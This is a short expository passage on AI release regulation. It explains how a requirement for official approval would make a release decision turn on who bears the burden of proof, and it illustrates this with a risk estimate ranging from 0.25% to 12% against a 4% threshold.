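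Government AI safety institutes already test models for dangerous capabilities before release. They can report what a model did in a test without estimating the probability of catastrophe. But if a law made release depend on official approval, the regulator would have to turn those reports into a decision. That decision could then depend on the burden of proof as well as the forecast. If the estimated risk ranged from 0.25% to 12%, the model would stay off the market if developers had to show that the risk was below 4%, but it could be released if the regulator had to show that the risk was above 4%.
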